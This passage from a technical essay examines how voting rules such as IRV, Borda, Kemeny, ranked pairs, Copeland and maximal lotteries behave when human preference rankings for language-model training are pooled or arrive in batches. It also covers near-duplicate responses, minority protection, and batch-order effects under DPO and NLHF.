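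Under ranked pairs and Copeland's rule, batches can agree on a winner or a full ranking and the pool can still produce a different one. Conitzer and Sandholm construct two batches of four options that both give the order A, B, C, D under ranked pairs, while the pool gives B, C, D, A. In each batch a majority prefers D to A, but the rule skips that majority because larger ones have already placed A above D. These larger majorities link A to D through B in the first batch and through C in the second. In the pool, the majority for D over A is the largest of all, so the rule locks it in first and A finishes last.

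Copeland's rule ignores the size of each majority. In an example with five options, it gives the order A, B, C, D, E in both batches but puts B ahead of A when the batches are pooled. Comparing the batches' complete orders is a useful check under IRV or Kemeny's rule, but under ranked pairs or Copeland's rule the pooled order can differ even when the batch orders match.

### Randomising the choice

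A rule can also return probabilities instead of a single winner. Maximal lotteries, which the economist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984, are the probabilistic counterpart of Condorcet winners. Write *M*(X, Y) for the number of raters who prefer X to Y minus the number who prefer Y to X. A lottery that gives each option X the probability *p*(X) is maximal if, for every option Y,

Σ *p*(X) · *M*(X, Y) ≥ 0.

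An option drawn from the maximal lottery does at least as well on average as any fixed rival. If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets probability 1. In batch 1 of the 19-rater example, which has no Condorcet winner, the lottery gives A probability 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6.

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, meaning that a lottery that is maximal in each of two batches is also maximal in the pool. This holds because margins add when batches merge, and so do the inequalities that define a maximal lottery. However, the two batches must share the entire lottery, not just the most likely option. In the example, B is the most likely choice in batch 1 and certain in batch 2, yet its probability in the pool is zero because A has become the Condorcet winner.

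Population-consistency is also weaker than full reinforcement, because the pool may have extra maximal lotteries. Brandl and colleagues give the example of two batches with exactly opposite preferences. Pooling them cancels all the margins, so every lottery becomes maximal, even if the batches shared only one. This cannot happen when the pool has an odd number of complete rankings, since its maximal lottery is then unique.

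Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies the idea to language models. It trains a model to give responses that raters would, on average, prefer to those of any rival model. The solution to this objective alone is a maximal lottery, but in practice NLHF also adds a penalty, of strength τ, for moving away from the starting model. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) proves that the result approaches a maximal lottery only as τ shrinks to zero.

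*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) warns that the guarantees of maximal lotteries hold for some kinds of penalty but can fail for others. Population-consistency still holds under the penalty in NLHF if both batches contain complete rankings and training uses the same starting model and the same τ. The solution is the distribution that is the best response to itself after subtracting the penalty. If both batches have the same solution, it is also the solution for their weighted average, which is the pool. Two real batches will rarely produce exactly the same distribution, so this guarantee has little practical use except when both have the same strong favourite.

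Randomising is less of a problem for language models than for elections. Conitzer and colleagues point out that models' responses are already somewhat random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair.

Another drawback of NLHF is that moving a response up in one rater's ranking can make the model less likely to give it. Holliday and colleagues prove that this can happen when τ is below 1/8, even if all the rankings are complete. In one case they computed from real rankings, with τ = 0.01, raising a response in one ranking cut its probability from 0.59 to 0.45. The original NLHF experiments reported results at τ = 0.008.

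### The cost of near-duplicates

Suppose six of ten raters prefer response A to response B, so A wins under Borda. The developer then samples a third response, B′, that repeats B with slightly worse wording, and every rater places it just below B. Six raters now rank the responses A, B, B′ and four rank them B, B′, A. B has 14 Borda points, A has 12 and B′ has four, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Under IRV, B′ has no first places and is eliminated, and A still wins by six to four.

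A reward model fitted to these rankings produces the same error, because it follows the Borda order when comparisons are balanced. According to Hollender and Kraiczy, a 2025 analysis of clone sensitivity by Procaccia and co-authors shows that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can remove the problem. In the ten-rater example, ignoring the comparisons between B and B′ is enough to put A back on top.

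Near-duplicates are common in preference data because a model that answers the same prompt several times often repeats itself. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) prove that no non-random rule can both resist near-duplicates and satisfy reinforcement, given mild conditions such as one extra voter always being able to break a tie. Their result covers rules that use only the rankings, so it would not apply to a method that also compared the text of the responses.

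Maximal lotteries avoid this conflict by randomising. Brandl and colleagues prove that maximal lotteries are the only rule with both population-consistency and a strong form of clone resistance. That resistance covers exact clones, which every rater ranks next to each other, but *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that approximate clones can change a maximal lottery however close the approximation is.

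The table compares the rules. The last column refers to exact clones.

| Rule | Shared winner survives pooling | Shared ranking survives pooling | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Resists clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | No | Yes, except in some ties | No | Yes |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kemeny | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copeland | No | No | Yes | No |
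| Maximal lotteries | Only if the whole lottery is shared | Gives no ranking | Yes | Yes |

The entry for Copeland's rule and clones follows from batch 1 of the 19-rater example. Each response there has one head-to-head victory, so all three tie. If a copy of B is added just below B in every ranking, A and B have two victories each and C still has one, so C is no longer tied for first.

A developer can reduce the effect of near-duplicates on Borda results by removing them before raters see them. Software can compare the texts and keep one response from each similar group, which also saves raters' time. It will miss some pairs, and it may discard a response with a small but important difference, such as a corrected number. Near-duplicates are still easier to manage here than in an election, where nobody can remove a candidate for resembling another.

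### The cost to minorities

IRV also gives minorities some protection. Lederer proves that it is the only rule for producing rankings that combines four properties:

- The basic conditions of anonymity, neutrality and continuity.
- Quasi-reinforcement, the slightly weaker form of reinforcement that IRV satisfies even with ties.
- Independence at the bottom: deleting the last option leaves the order of the others unchanged.
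- Minority protection: with *m* options, one that more than 1/*m* of the raters rank first never comes last.

IRV satisfies the last condition because the option with the fewest first places has at most 1/*m* of them.

Suppose four raters rank ABC, four rank BCA and three rank CBA. A has more than a third of the first places. Borda gives B 15 points, C 10 and A 8, so A comes last. IRV eliminates C first and gives the order B, A, C.

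The protection has no effect if a developer trains only on the winner, which is B either way, but it matters when the whole order becomes training data. IRV then produces the label "A over C", which reflects the four raters who put A first but contradicts the seven who prefer C to A. Borda produces "C over A". Developers who want a model to reflect the range of its raters' views may prefer IRV's order, but those who want each label to follow the majority will not.

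### When new data keep arriving

If a developer always pools the rankings before counting, reinforcement matters little. The developer can then choose a rule for its other properties, and IRV's resistance to near-duplicates counts in its favour.

This argument is weaker when training must start before all the data is in. A developer may train on the first batch and later find that the pooled count has changed the target. Borda prevents this when the new batch has the same winner as the old one. But no rule can keep a target fixed when new raters disagree strongly enough. Ordinary disagreement between small panels is also far more common than the paradox.

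Training in stages raises a different problem because it combines the batches through updates to the model instead of in a count. Holliday and colleagues study this in an idealised setting where training can set the probability of each response separately. DPO then multiplies each response's starting probability by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its Bradley-Terry score in the batch and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. If the model after batch 1 becomes the starting point for batch 2, the two exponents add, so the order of the batches makes no difference.

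The same formula implies that a response with the highest score in both batches gets the largest total boost, even when comparisons are uneven. In the earlier example, where raters compared A and B only with C, fitting the pooled comparisons put B first. Training in stages gives A a total score of 3.35 and B 2.40, so A stays first.

One drawback of staged training is that the boosts add instead of averaging, so two similar batches move the model about twice as far from its starting point as one pooled run would. Doubling β in each stage corrects for this. Another drawback is that batch size has no direct effect on the scores, so a batch of ten raters can count as much as a batch of 1,000.

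Holliday and colleagues suggest a loss called Borda-IPO that avoids both drawbacks. It multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its Borda score. Since Borda scores add across batches and grow with the number of raters, training in stages gives exactly the same result as training on the pool. However, Borda-IPO shares Borda's weakness to near-duplicates.

Under NLHF, the order of the batches can determine the outcome. Holliday and colleagues tested this on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset with 1,399 sets of rankings, in each of which about 17 people on average ranked four responses. For one prompt, they split the raters into two groups and calculated the result of training on one group after the other. In one order, the model almost always gave the fourth response, and in the other order it almost always gave the second. At τ = 0.01, at least 18% to 21% of the sets, depending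 on the base model, could be split so that the order mattered. In half of those cases, changing the order moved at least 35% of the probability between responses.

These percentages, like McCune and Wilson's, come from searching for a split that produces the paradox, so they overstate the risk for batches fixed in advance. CoVal would also allow a first direct count of IRV reversals on model responses, but Holliday and colleagues did not include IRV.

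Even under DPO, an order of scores that satisfies reinforcement does not determine the model's output, because the final probabilities also depend on the base model. In one CoVal example, adding a rater who ranked a response first cut its calculated probability from 0.87 to 0.27. The base model had given another response a much higher probability, and the extra ranking changed the fitted scores just enough for that initial difference to matter again.

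The case for a scoring rule is strongest when organisations will release only their winners. If they all used Borda and all report A, A is certain to win the pooled Borda count. If they all used IRV, A may still lose the pooled IRV count. When the reported winners differ, the pooled result can't be determined under either rule without more information. For Borda, each organisation must then release one total per response, which is nine numbers for nine responses, compared with 2,304 for IRV. A computer can send either set in a fraction of a second, so the difference matters only if the organisations object to revealing the extra detail that IRV requires.
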